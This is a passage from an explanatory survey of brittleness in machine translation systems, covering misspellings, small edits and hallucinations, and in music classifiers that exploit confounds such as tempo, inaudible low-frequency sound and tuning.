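The high scores on natural errors may be due partly to overlap between the training and test sentences. The misspellings in both came from the same table, and Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge that some replacements appeared in both sets. The network may have learned particular wrong spellings as if they were extra vocabulary, which would not help with a misspelling missing from the table.

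Synthetic errors are easy to generate, but none of the networks that Belinkov and Bisk trained on them alone could cope with real ones. They examined about 40 natural German errors by hand and found that 34 per cent were phonetic spellings ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32 per cent were missing letters, neither of which their synthetic errors imitated.

Karpukhin and colleagues added the missing kind of error to their training text. A program left each word unchanged with a probability of 60 per cent, and had a 10 per cent chance each of deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one or swapping two. It generated new errors each time a sentence was repeated in training. The test used only natural errors, at the highest density the table allowed.

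| Source language | Clean text | Natural errors, ordinary training | Natural errors, noisy training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 39.6 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 27.5 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

Scores on clean text changed by less than one point. Most of the gain on misspelled text came from letter deletion. Leaving deletion out of the German mixture reduced the 10.9-point gain by 8.4 points, while leaving out swaps reduced it by 0.3. This fits the large share of missing letters among the natural errors and probably explains why the earlier synthetic training failed.

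The gain depends on the density of errors, however. With 2.4 per cent of German words misspelled, it was 0.2 points, and with 1.6 per cent of Czech words misspelled, the noisy training lowered the score very slightly. The training also brought no overall gain on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts. The score for English to French fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and for French to English it rose from 23.6 to 24.1. Karpukhin and colleagues plausibly suggest that such posts contain few random slips. They differ from edited text in their new words, borrowed English, emoticons, loose grammar and deliberate short forms such as "catho" for "catholique". Training on random single-letter deletions is poor preparation for short forms that conventionally drop half the letters of a word.

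### Edits that introduce no error

In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) made small edits that, unlike misspellings, leave a sentence correct, so faulty input cannot explain a bad translation. A program deleted a common adverb, raised a number by one to five, changed the gender of a pronoun, or inserted a word where the resulting five-word phrase was common in the training data. It made the matching edit in the reference translation, and produced about 10,000 altered sentences from news test sets for German and English.

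A transformer correctly translated one of the original sentences as "I am relieved and very modest". When the program removed "sehr" ("very"), the translation became "I am easier and modest", although the word for "relieved" and the words before it had not changed. In another case, changing the number of elderly passengers on a coach from 43 to 45 produced a translation about an accident involving "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

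These edits do not quite fit the definition of a superficial change, because they alter the correct translation in one place. The rest of the translation should stay as good as it was. Fadaee and Monz first measured how much of the output changed. They called a change major if the two translations were more than ten single-piece edits apart and the edits spread over more than ten pieces. An ideal system would change only one or two pieces. The variations caused a major change in a recurrent network's output 18 per cent of the time and in a transformer's 13 per cent of the time.

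A large change in a translation may be a harmless paraphrase, so annotators compared the quality of the translations. They judged 400 randomly chosen items in all and found a change in quality for 26 per cent of the variations with the recurrent network and 19 per cent with the transformer. These figures measure instability, including improvements as well as declines, so the share of good translations that an edit spoiled must be lower. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about the gap between the two networks.

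Changing a number in a sentence allowed a finer test, because it yields many variants that should be equally hard to translate. BLEU varied across the variants of a sentence by an average of 4.0 points for the recurrent network and 3.8 for the transformer. Fadaee and Monz suspect that the networks do not build the meaning of a sentence from its parts, but they did not test this explanation.

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) gives a Chinese example in which changing a pronoun caused a similar failure. A transformer correctly translated the opening as "he is a handicapped person". When the character for "he" was replaced by the one for "she", the translation became "one of her handicapped people".

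Their remedy was to train on word changes chosen to hurt. For a word xᵢ in a training sentence, the program computes the gradient g, the direction in which moving the word's vector would most increase the translation error. A language model proposes ten other words likely to occur in that position, and the program picks the one that lies most nearly in the harmful direction:

x′ = the candidate x for which the cosine of the angle between e(x) − e(xᵢ) and g is largest.

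The network then trains on the altered sentence, with the original translation as the right answer, and on a similarly altered version of the output side. Training on random misspellings had at best left scores on clean text about the same. Compared with ordinary transformers, this method raised them by up to 2.8 BLEU points for Chinese to English and by 1.6 for English to German.

When a program replaces a word with one that a language model finds likely in that position, the new word may not mean the same thing. If the program changes "he" to "she" but keeps a translation with "he", it trains the network to ignore the difference. The gains on clean text suggest that this did little harm overall, but a few wrong pronouns would barely change a BLEU score.

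### Translations unrelated to the source

In the most extreme failures, the output has no connection with the input. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, usually cited under Katherine Lee's name) described translations "completely untethered from the source material", called them hallucinations, and found that many common network designs were susceptible. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) give an example in which a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls became a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". The source sentence in that example had not been altered. A hallucination is evidence of brittleness only if the system translated the unaltered sentence acceptably.

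The standard test makes sure of this with two thresholds. It uses a version of BLEU that mainly counts shared single words, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the form that Raunak and colleagues use, the procedure is:

1. Translate the sentence, and keep it only if the output scores above 0.09 against the reference.
2. Insert a common word at the beginning of the source sentence and translate again.
3. Count a hallucination if the new output scores below 0.01 against the first output, meaning that the two have almost no words in common.
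4. Repeat with other inserted words.

Adding a stray word to the start of a sentence makes it slightly ungrammatical, and a word such as "not" could change its meaning. Neither effect would justify a translation that shares almost nothing with the previous one, so validity is less of a concern here than in most tests.

*Hallucination*, a web page summarising the 2018 experiments, reports that inserting words into German news sentences made a recurrent network hallucinate in 73 per cent of its English translations when it chose the likeliest next piece at each step. The rate was 48 per cent with beam search, which keeps several partial translations in play. A small transformer hallucinated about 15 per cent of the time. The test tries many words on every sentence and counts the sentence if any of them causes a hallucination, so 73 per cent is a worst-case figure.

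Inserting a rare word into a sentence harms its translation more than inserting a common one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) took 200 well-translated Romanian sentences and inserted a symbol that stands for any word outside the vocabulary. Translation quality fell sharply, most of all when the symbol came early in the sentence. Inserting the common Romanian word "e" in the same positions did less harm.

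Why should one word have this effect? Raunak and colleagues proposed that the vulnerable sentences are those the network has memorised. They trained ten transformers on different random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, each holding about 101,000 pairs. For each training sentence i they calculated

mem(i) = average score on i of networks trained with i − average score on i of networks trained without i.

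A sentence has a high memorisation value if the network translates it well only when it was in the training data. In one experiment, 30 common words were inserted, one at a time, into the 100 most memorised sentences and into 100 random ones. The insertions caused 431 hallucinations across 51 of the memorised sentences, but only one hallucination among the random sentences.

The size of this difference depends on the metric used to score translations when calculating memorisation. The figures of 51 against 1 come from a measure of shared letter strings. With BLEU they were 42 against 2, and with a measure that accepts only an exact match to the reference, 8 against 4. The sentences came from the training data, whereas a user's sentences are mostly new, so memorisation explains which training sentences are fragile better than it explains failures on unfamiliar text.

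*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) estimated how much each piece of the source sentence contributed to a transformer's output. It found that a network for a single language pair largely ignored the source during hallucinations. The study induced these hallucinations by disturbing the beginning of the output, so the finding may not fully apply to altered source sentences. It is still consistent with the output for such sentences, which is often good English that does not derive from the German.

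Agarwal and colleagues significantly reduced hallucinations by adding altered sentences to the training data, although according to *Hallucination* this worked best when the inserted words were of the same kinds, and in the same positions, as those in training.

Larger multilingual systems seldom hallucinate after a light edit. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and M2M, a family of networks covering 100 languages, on translation from English into 31 languages. They misspelled words, inserted common words at the start or changed capital letters, using only sentences that all the systems had translated acceptably. For the five languages with the most training data, ChatGPT and all three sizes of M2M produced no hallucinations. For seven languages with little data, the average rates ran from 0.06 per cent for ChatGPT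 to 0.30 per cent for the largest M2M network. These rates cover only minimal edits and an extreme kind of failure, so they are not directly comparable with the 73 per cent, and the systems may still have made many ordinary translation errors.

### Larger networks and language models

By 2024 the warnings about misspelled text rested largely on networks that few people still used. Peters and Martins therefore repeated the misspelling tests on four kinds of system. OPUS is a set of small transformers, each for one language pair, and the English–French one has 233 million weights. The others are NLLB, the transformer for 202 languages; Tower, a language model with 7 billion weights that its developers adapted for translation between ten languages; and GPT-3.5. They altered between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in the FLORES-200 sentences and fitted a line to the decline in COMET. Its slope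 is the number of points a system would lose if every word contained an error. For English to French the slopes were:

| Error in each altered word | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | −71.0 | −21.8 | −18.7 | −4.5 |
| A letter dropped | −64.3 | −21.6 | −18.6 | −7.3 |
| A letter doubled | −47.4 | −3.6 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| A neighbouring key | −73.4 | −25.1 | −27.1 | −8.2 |

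On clean text the four systems scored between 87.7 and 88.8, so a buyer who compared them on a standard test would have seen almost no difference. With a swap in every word, OPUS lost most of its score, while GPT-3.5 lost only about four and a half points.

Robust systems can also make errors that are harder to notice. As the share of swapped words grew, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent sentences, even where the translation had become less accurate. With Nematus, readers could at least see that something was wrong, because it resorted to word-for-word copying.

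Large size and training on many languages, both of which OPUS lacks, are not enough to make a system robust, even together. Peters and Martins compared two networks of similar size that both cover many languages, an NLLB network with 1.3 billion weights and an M2M network with 1.2 billion. Under swaps, the NLLB network declined much like the 3.3-billion version of NLLB, while the M2M network did nearly as badly as OPUS. An NLLB network with 600 million weights did better than the M2M network, which is twice its size, but worse than the 1.3-billion NLLB network. The experiment does not show whether size or training on many languages is necessary, because it included no large network for a single language pair. Peters and Martins do not identify the missing factor, but one candidate is the amount of misspelled text in the training data.

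The number of subword pieces does not explain the differences either. Keyboard errors more than doubled the average number of pieces per English word for OPUS and raised it from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, yet GPT-3.5 lost about a ninth as many points as OPUS. After swaps in every Korean word, Tower's sequences of pieces overlapped with the clean ones much more than NLLB's did (an F1 of 50.0 against 27.6), but Tower lost slightly more when translating into English. Splitting a word into unfamiliar pieces makes it harder to recognise, but the effect on translation seems to depend on what the later layers have learned to do with such pieces.

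The systems ranked in the same order on real social media text. On Reddit posts translated from English to French, OPUS had a COMET score of 77.5, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. Only about 2.2 per cent of the English words in the posts are misspelled, and the posts have no corrected version, so the gaps between systems may reflect unfamiliar vocabulary more than errors. Further training on Reddit posts raised the scores of both OPUS and NLLB by nearly two points, whereas the synthetic errors of Karpukhin and colleagues had brought no improvement on such text.

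A second collection, MultiLexNorm, comes closer to isolating the errors, because it pairs posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions that people corrected by hand. It has no reference translations. Peters and Martins therefore used QE, a network that estimates the quality of a translation from the source and the output alone. If x is the corrected post, y the translation of the corrected post and y′ the translation of the original one, the loss is

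ΔQE = QE(x, y) − QE(x, y′).

When about 7 per cent of the English words were non-standard, the loss for English to German was 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. For Spanish to English the range was narrower, from 2.8 to 0.9. The systems ranked in the same order on real errors as on synthetic ones, but the gaps between them were smaller.

Correcting the source text before translation had helped Google Translate only modestly. Peters and Martins trained a large network to correct English spelling. When at least half the words were altered, it raised the English–French scores of OPUS, the weak system, by more than 40 COMET points, but slightly lowered those of GPT-3.5, the strong one. On clean text it lowered scores by at most 0.11 points. On the Reddit posts it lowered the average for every system by at least one point. With Tower as the translator, it improved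 29 per cent of the posts and harmed 35 per cent, so a corrector that changed only the posts it would improve could still be useful.

### Typing errors and rare languages in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests use more realistic typing errors and include languages with less training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates typing on the keyboards of 12 languages. It is more likely to put errors in longer words and towards the end of a word. It replaces a letter only with one from a neighbouring key, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. For seven of the languages, at least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked natural. In English, they judged the errors natural in an average of 10.0 of the program's 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 of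 15 sentences whose errors were placed without regard to the keyboard. Arabic was the only one of the seven languages in which the program's errors were not judged natural more often.

The tests covered 18 open language models with between 1 and 13 billion weights, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, on translation and other tasks. Errors lowered performance throughout. The realistic errors did less harm than the careless ones, possibly because similar slips occur in the text the models trained on. Older tests with arbitrary letter changes may therefore overstate the harm to these models in ordinary use. Performance fell less for common languages than for rare ones, and less for translation from English than for translation into it.

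The errors are always in the source text, so the last result means the models handle misspelled English better than misspelled Hindi or Georgian. The slopes that Peters and Martins measured show the same pattern for language models. With swapped letters, Tower's slope was −18.7 from English to French and −27.6 from French to English. GPT-3.5's slope was −4.8 from English to Korean and −20.9 from Korean to English. NLLB and OPUS, which trained on parallel texts, showed no such advantage for English in the French experiment. This difference would be expected if robustness depends on how well the training data covers misspellings, because language models usually train on far more English, misspellings included, than on any other language.

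These 18 models are all much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how those systems would translate a misspelled sentence. They are more relevant to people who run small models on their own machines or adapt them to languages that large developers neglect. *Lius* (2026) describes one such adaptation, for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. When the Indonesian word "kemudian" ("then") was mistyped as "emudian", the model still produced a suitable phrase, "abis itu". The paper gives only a few examples and no scores, but they show that such a model can sometimes recover a misspelled word.

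According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), translation from Sinhala into English is especially prone to output unrelated to the source, because a model trained on little Sinhala and a lot of English can write a plausible English sentence that has nothing to do with the original. The paper's detector, trained to mark the invented words, reached an F1 of 0.84 on a test set of deliberately corrupted translations.

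Two other recent evaluations found unfaithful translations of unaltered input. For *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language with few written resources. Across five language models, typically 15 to 17 per cent of the translations contained invented or inconsistent content, and prompts with information about the dialect reduced this to between 12.6 and 13.8 per cent. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, were often entirely unrelated to the source, in many cases for every sentence in a set of medical conversations.

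These failures show a lack of basic competence rather than brittleness. A system with a BLEU score of around 10, like the weakest of these, produces few good translations that an altered input could spoil.

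## Music systems that score well without using the music

A music classifier outputs only a label, so a correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it. Researchers found that some of the best scores on standard music datasets came from properties of the recordings that had little to do with what the labels were supposed to describe. The scores fell sharply when the researchers slightly altered those properties.

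### Clever Hans and the idea of a confound

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany at the start of the twentieth century that appeared to do arithmetic. Anyone could ask him to add, multiply or factor numbers, and he would tap out the answer with his hoof. His trainer had taught him for four years and believed that he understood numbers. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him on the same questions under different conditions, Hans failed if he wore a blindfold or if nobody present knew the answer. According to *How music listening programmes can be easily fooled* (Sturm, 2015), people tended to bow slightly as they asked a question and straighten up when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to start and stop on those movements.

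The questioner's posture was a confound, a property irrelevant to the task that happens to correlate with the right answer. Sturm and Flexer give a medical example in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (2023). If doctors test two blood-pressure medicines by giving one to young patients and the other to elderly ones, a difference in the results could come from the medicine or from age. Recruiting more patients in the same way would not separate the two. In a music dataset, tempo or recording equipment can be a confound if it differs from one label to the next.

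In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, Sturm (2014) called a system that succeeds in this way a "horse". In a message to colleagues that year, *On horses in MIR*, Sturm defined a horse as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat but is "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". Sturm added that the word was not meant as an insult.

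A statistically significant score can still come from a confound. Kereliuk and colleagues calculated a probability below 10⁻⁶² that random guessing would match their system's score on a cleaned version of GTZAN, the ten-genre dataset. That rules out luck, but the system could still have relied on something other than the music, just as the horse Clever Hans answered correctly by reading his questioners' body language.

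### How to test for a confound

The 2014 paper applied two experiments to three leading systems. In the form that Sturm used in 2016, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the system and note which test recordings it labels correctly.
2. Choose a way of altering the recordings that leaves the labelled property as it was, and listen to some of the results to make sure.
3. To deflate the score, take each correctly labelled recording and alter it by 1 per cent, then 2 per cent and so on, until the label becomes wrong.
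4. To inflate the score, alter each wrongly labelled recording in the same way until the label becomes right.
5. Record how much alteration it takes to bring the score down to the level of guessing, or up to 100 per cent.

If very small alterations are enough to affect the system's labels, the system depends on whatever they changed. Repeating the test with a different alteration narrows down what that is. The evidence is how small the alterations are. Both halves of the procedure search for alterations that work, so neither gives a failure rate for ordinary recordings. The inflated score is particularly easy to misread, because a system with unstable labels will eventually hit on the right one if someone tries enough alterations.

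Sturm had tried an earlier version of the idea in 2012 on two genre recognisers, neither a deep network. One combined the votes of many very simple decision trees. The other represented each new recording as a mixture of a few training recordings and chose the genre that contributed most. On GTZAN they scored 77.6 and 82.0 per cent. Both labelled "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, as country. Sturm then passed the song through a bank of 90 filters, each covering a narrow range of frequencies, and switched some of them off. Depending on the filter settings, the first system labelled the song as any of the ten genres, and the second as any of eight.

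Some of those settings removed much of the sound, but many changed it only slightly. With most of the filters still on, the first system labelled the song disco, pop, reggae or rock. People can recognise a song's genre on AM or FM radio, so a recogniser should tolerate such filtering.

Sturm also ran the test in reverse. A program randomly combined four short loops from a music-making application, and each system selected the combinations it rated as highly typical of a genre, about one in five. Listeners could not recognise the genres of the selected examples. The systems' confident labels therefore had little to do with what listeners mean by "disco" or "blues", even though both systems matched GTZAN's labels about 80% of the time.

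### Copies and repeated artists in GTZAN

The GTZAN dataset is part of the reason. For ten years it had no list of its contents, and few of its users seem to have listened to it. Among 100 published works that used the dataset, Sturm found only five by other researchers that showed any sign that anyone had listened to it. The 1,000 excerpts come from at most 329 artists, and more than a third of the reggae is by Bob Marley, but one of those five works reported the impression that no artist appeared twice.

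Besides the 50 exact copies, Sturm found 21 cases of excerpts from the same recording and 13 of different versions of the same song. "Lady Marmalade" and "Bootylicious" each appear four times under pop. One reggae excerpt is so distorted that 25 of its 30 seconds are useless. Sturm also compared the tags that last.fm users had given each song or artist with the tags typical of its GTZAN genre, and counted 93 excerpts as mislabelled. Taking some of these into account, Sturm estimated that a perfect recogniser would agree with GTZAN's labels only about 94.5 per cent of the time.

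Duplicate recordings in GTZAN help some systems more than others. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new recording the label of the most similar training recording, will find an exact match for any test excerpt whose copy is in the training set. A system that stores only the average properties of each genre gains much less. Two systems with the same score on a random split of GTZAN may therefore perform differently on new music.

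Kereliuk and colleagues made a fault-filtered division of the data, removing copies and keeping any artist from appearing in both the training and test sets, and deep networks scored much lower on it than on a random division. They trained networks with three hidden layers and fed the values computed in those layers to a separate classifier that combined the votes of 500 decision trees. They tried 16 variants, which differed in the size of the network, the layers used and the training method. The variants scored between 68.4 and 81.2 per cent on the random division and between 40.3 and 50.3 per cent on the fault-filtered one. The four that used all three layers scored 76 to 81 per cent on the random division and 42 to 49 per cent on the fault-filtered one.

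Earlier researchers had used scores on the random division of GTZAN to argue that deep networks learn better descriptions of music than people can design. Kereliuk and colleagues therefore built a simple baseline from a basic statistical classifier and long-established sound measurements, mainly of the spectrum's broad shape. It beat all but one of the 16 deep variants on the fault-filtered division. The deep networks did much better than the baseline on a second dataset, of Latin music, which also kept the artists used for training and testing separate. Deep learning could therefore help with some music data, but the GTZAN results had not been good evidence of that.

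A fall in score between two divisions of a dataset is not in itself brittleness, because nobody altered a recording that the system had labelled correctly. An artist's identity can also be a relevant cue to genre. A person who recognises Bob Marley's voice, for example, can sensibly answer "reggae". Identity becomes a confound when the purpose is to label artists who were not in the training data, which is what most users of a genre recogniser would want.

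### Sound below the range of hearing

In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (2016), Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar found a stranger cue in some of the best-scoring systems built on the scattering transform, a fixed series of filters that describes how the energy in a recording varies over frequency and time. The filters come in layers, but the systems learned with a support vector machine, an older method that draws boundaries between classes, rather than a deep network.

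Working through the design, they noticed that some of the filters responded to frequencies below 20 hertz, which people cannot hear. They removed most of the energy below 20 hertz from the test recordings and checked that they could hear no difference. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing would score 10:

| Description of the sound | Random division | Same, without inaudible sound | Fault-filtered division | Same, without inaudible sound |
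|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 78.0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 53.2 |

Applying the same filter to every test recording lowered one system's score by almost 48 percentage points. This is an unusually clean case of brittleness because the filter's effect was inaudible, so it cannot have changed the genre, and nobody searched for the most harmful filter.

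In another experiment, a decision tree used only the measurements below 20 hertz. On the random division it scored 60.4 per cent, close to the 61 per cent that GTZAN's creators had reported in 2002 for a system using the whole sound. On the fault-filtered division it scored 22.5 per cent. So large a drop suggests that the inaudible sound mostly identified particular artists or recordings, perhaps through the equipment or the way the discs were copied. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues did not trace where this sound came from.

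The results do not show that these systems needed the inaudible sound to do well. The researchers describe training on the original recordings and filtering only the test recordings, so the classifiers received values unlike any in the training data. A system trained on filtered recordings might have learned to use the audible sound instead, and the researchers suggest filtering before training as a remedy.

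### Ballroom dances recognised by their speed

The BALLROOM dataset has 698 half-minute recordings of dance music with labels such as "tango" and "waltz". Its makers intended it to test whether a system can learn repeated rhythmic patterns. They took the recordings from a website that sold music for dance competitions, whose rules set a narrow range of speeds for each dance. A label in this dataset can therefore stand for a rhythm, a dance or a speed.

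In a 2016 study, Sturm asked which of these a successful deep network had learned. The network used a design by Aggelos Pikrakis that had won a 2013 contest in recognising Latin music genres. Sturm trained it on 492 BALLROOM recordings and tested it on the remaining 206. There were seven labels, so guessing would score 14.3 per cent.

The network does not receive the sound itself. A program first describes the sound at steps of 5 milliseconds over a ten-second segment. It then compares the description with a copy of itself shifted by l steps, for every l from 1 to 800, which covers delays of up to four seconds. If M is the sequence of descriptions, the difference at shift l is

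d(l) = ‖M without its last l steps − M without its first l steps‖ / (number of steps compared).

When the music repeats itself after l steps, d(l) is small. The program converts these low points into peaks and passes the resulting 800 numbers to the network. The comparison discards most of the information about pitch and instruments, so the network is very unlikely to be recognising melodies, harmonies or the bandoneon, an accordion-like instrument that occurs only in the tangos.

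The design also explains why a small change of speed could matter so much. At 120 beats a minute, a beat lasts half a second, and the peaks fall at 0.5 seconds, 1 second and so on up to 4 seconds. Speeding the music up by 5 per cent moves the peak at 4 seconds to about 3.81 seconds, a shift of 38 places in the list of 800 numbers. The network's first layer has a separate weight for each place, so the network has no built-in way to match the two lists as the same rhythm at different speeds.

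### Five experiments on one network

The first experiment lowered and raised the network's score by changing the speed of the music. Changes of at most 6 per cent were enough to reduce the network to guessing or to correct all 16 of its original errors. Changing the pitch by as much as 16 per cent had little effect. Sturm made the network mislabel the cha-cha-chas in the test, most of them as tangos, by speeding them up by an average of only 3.7 beats a minute.

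The second experiment tested the network on speed alone. Sturm made 200 artificial recordings, each a burst of noise repeated at a steady rate between 50 and 260 times a minute. The network confidently labelled many of them as particular dances. For jive, quickstep and tango, the rates that produced confident labels matched the speeds of those dances in the training data. For cha-cha-cha and rumba, the rates were double the speeds in the training data, and for samba they were half.

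In the third experiment, Sturm stressed every second, third or fourth burst to create a simple metre. A waltz has three beats to the bar, so a system that recognised waltz rhythm should have favoured "waltz" when he stressed every third burst. The tested system showed no clear preference for it, and most labels stayed the same whichever bursts he stressed.

In the fourth experiment, Sturm went back to the real music and used a fixed set of changes instead of a search, altering the length of every test recording by up to 15 per cent in either direction, at 32 settings. The network labelled only about 47 per cent of the altered cha-cha-chas correctly. It did best on waltzes, at 66 per cent, and got most of the altered recordings of every other dance wrong. Sturm could also choose the label by setting the speed exactly. The network labelled every cha-cha-cha in the test a rumba at 95 to 96.5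 beats a minute, a tango at 129 to 130.5, a waltz at about 140 to 144 and a samba at 144.5 to 147.5.

For the last experiment, a program composed 6,020 random drum and cymbal patterns at the right speed for a jive, with four beats to the bar. The network labelled 447 of them with the highest possible confidence, including 128 as jive and 122 as waltz. Sturm could hear little resemblance between the patterns and the dances. That is one person's judgement, but the 122 waltz labels are wrong regardless, because a waltz has three beats to the bar.

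All five results are consistent with the network recognising tempo, or something closely tied to it, and using some cue to decide when to double or halve it. Sturm showed that tempo carries enough information for this. A nearest-neighbour classifier that knew only the tempo of each recording got a large share of the labels right, and most of its errors were predictable from the overlaps in tempo between dances. After Sturm doubled the tempo for some dances and halved it for others, the classifier did about as well as the deep network. That adjustment used the correct labels, so the improved classifier could not work on unlabelled music. The result shows only that a system with some way of choosing between a tempo and its double could score this well without any knowledge of rhythm.

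The confound is not specific to deep learning. The simpler classifiers that Sturm and Flexer trained on BALLROOM scored between 66 and 72 per cent, compared with 12 to 16 per cent for guessing. Speed changes of up to 15 per cent reduced all their scores to the level of guessing too.

### Whether speed is irrelevant to a dance

A dance competition organiser might object that changing the tempo is not superficial if the label means competition music. BALLROOM's creators called tempo one of the most important features for determining dance genre.

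Sturm gave four replies. First, researchers usually treat rhythm and tempo as separate properties, and some deliberately design descriptions of rhythm that ignore tempo. Second, the competition rules determine which music is eligible for a contest, not its style, and several recordings in the dataset break them. Third, the dataset was meant to test the recognition of rhythmic patterns, so accepting tempo recognition instead changes the purpose of the test after the result is known. Fourth, a system that measures tempo is no use to someone who needs to find rhythmic patterns.

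The third and fourth replies are sound, but only for people who want rhythm recognised. The competition organiser wants dances recognised, and for that purpose the errors are better evidence. The rules allow 120 to 128 beats a minute for a cha-cha-cha and 124 to 132 for a tango, so speed alone cannot distinguish them between 124 and 128. Slowing a rumba from 100 beats a minute to 87 moves it from the permitted range for rumbas to the range for waltzes, but it still has four beats to the bar, so nobody could waltz to it. A sensible organiser would reject the recording as too slow, but the network has no label for that, and "waltz" is wrong whether the label refers to a rhythm or a dance.

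### When a "horse" is good enough

Sturm has also defended such systems up to a point. The 2015 article says that a "horse" may be entirely sufficient for a particular application, and that discovering one shows its makers what to improve. A shop that sells competition music could sort new discs by dance with a system that recognises only speed, because competition rules tie each dance to a speed. The same system would be a poor choice for an archive of folk recordings, however well it scored on BALLROOM, because folk musicians play a dance at whatever speed they like.

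It can even lead a developer to discard the better system. Suppose that a system really recognises the three-beat pattern of a waltz but guesses among the other six labels for everything else. It gets all the waltzes right and one in six of each of the other dances, so its accuracy averaged over the seven labels is

(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7, or about 28.6 per cent.

Sturm uses this example to show how a developer would throw away a system that had learned something about rhythm and keep one that had not.

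Thibault Langlois, replying to *On horses in MIR*, mainly blamed the datasets. Langlois suggested training on a very large collection and testing on a completely separate one, which would make it less likely that a good score came from a confound. A separate test set helps only if it lacks the confound. It would expose reliance on the inaudible rumble in GTZAN if the second collection came from other sources, but not reliance on the tempo of ballroom music if both collections contained competition discs. Researchers also have to suspect a particular confound before they can check whether the test set lacks it.

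### The same test on Latin music

The contest that Pikrakis's design had won used the Latin Music Dataset, which has 3,229 tracks in ten genres. Two professional dance teachers chose the recordings according to how people dance to them. The winning systems reached 77.6 per cent. Speed does not appear to be a confound in this dataset as it is in BALLROOM. If the network was sensitive to speed only because BALLROOM's labels were correlated with speed, it should have been less sensitive to speed here.

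*¿El Caballo Viejo? Latin Genre Recognition with Deep Learning and Spectral Periodicity* (2015) rebuilt the winning system and repeated the test. Again, speed changes of at most 6 per cent could greatly lower or raise its score. The study concludes that the system exploits some low-level property tied to absolute time, but does not identify that property.

The brittleness therefore appeared in both datasets, but the explanation for BALLROOM fits the Latin recordings less well. The Latin recordings may contain a subtler confound. Alternatively, the list of 800 delays may make any network built on it sensitive to speed, whatever the labels mean, because a rhythm at a new speed produces peaks where the training data may have had none. Testing a system with small alterations can show that it depends on speed, but showing that speed correlates with the labels requires a separate examination of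 the data, as Sturm provided for BALLROOM.

### Tuning

In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) studied tuning, which few people would think of as a cue to genre. Musicians usually tune so that the A above middle C has a frequency of 440 hertz, but old instruments, taste or a cold room can shift the tuning by a quarter-tone or more. A listener does not assign a song to a different genre because the whole performance is slightly higher in pitch.

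They took a network that other researchers had trained for music tagging, with convolutional layers followed by recurrent ones, and adapted it to genre recognition. It scored 88.0 per cent on GTZAN and 61.9 per cent on FMA-small, a set of 8,000 clips in eight genres. They then shifted the pitch of the test recordings without changing the speed. If a program multiplies every frequency by r, the shift in semitones (the smallest step on a piano) is

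s = 12 × log₂ r.

They varied r from 0.75 to 1.34 in steps of 0.01, covering about five semitones in each direction with four to six settings per semitone.

Accuracy declined as the shifts grew, as expected, since a large shift makes voices and instruments sound unnatural. But on both datasets, accuracy had local peaks at or near every whole semitone and dipped in between. The network was often more accurate on a recording shifted by a whole semitone than on one shifted by half a semitone, although the smaller shift changes the music less.

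The likely reason is that a shift of a whole semitone moves every note to the frequency of another standard note. A shift of half a semitone puts every note between the keys of a normally tuned piano, moving the A at 440 hertz, for example, to about 453. Flaws in the pitch-shifting software would not easily produce this pattern, because their effects should grow with the size of the shift rather than appear at some sizes and disappear at others. Qin and Lerch also reviewed the software's code and talked to its developers to make sure it did not favour particular shifts.

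The effect was strong in pop, slight in rock and absent in jazz. Qin and Lerch suggest that synthesisers default to 440 hertz while players of acoustic instruments tune by hand, so the training data for acoustic genres contain a wider range of tunings. They also note that genres with very high accuracy were hardly affected.

When Qin and Lerch added pitch-shifted copies to the training data, including some shifted by less than a semitone, the regular dips disappeared. Developers commonly augment music data with copies shifted only by whole semitones. Qin and Lerch warn that this could leave the weakness in place, because the shifted copies still have standard tuning.

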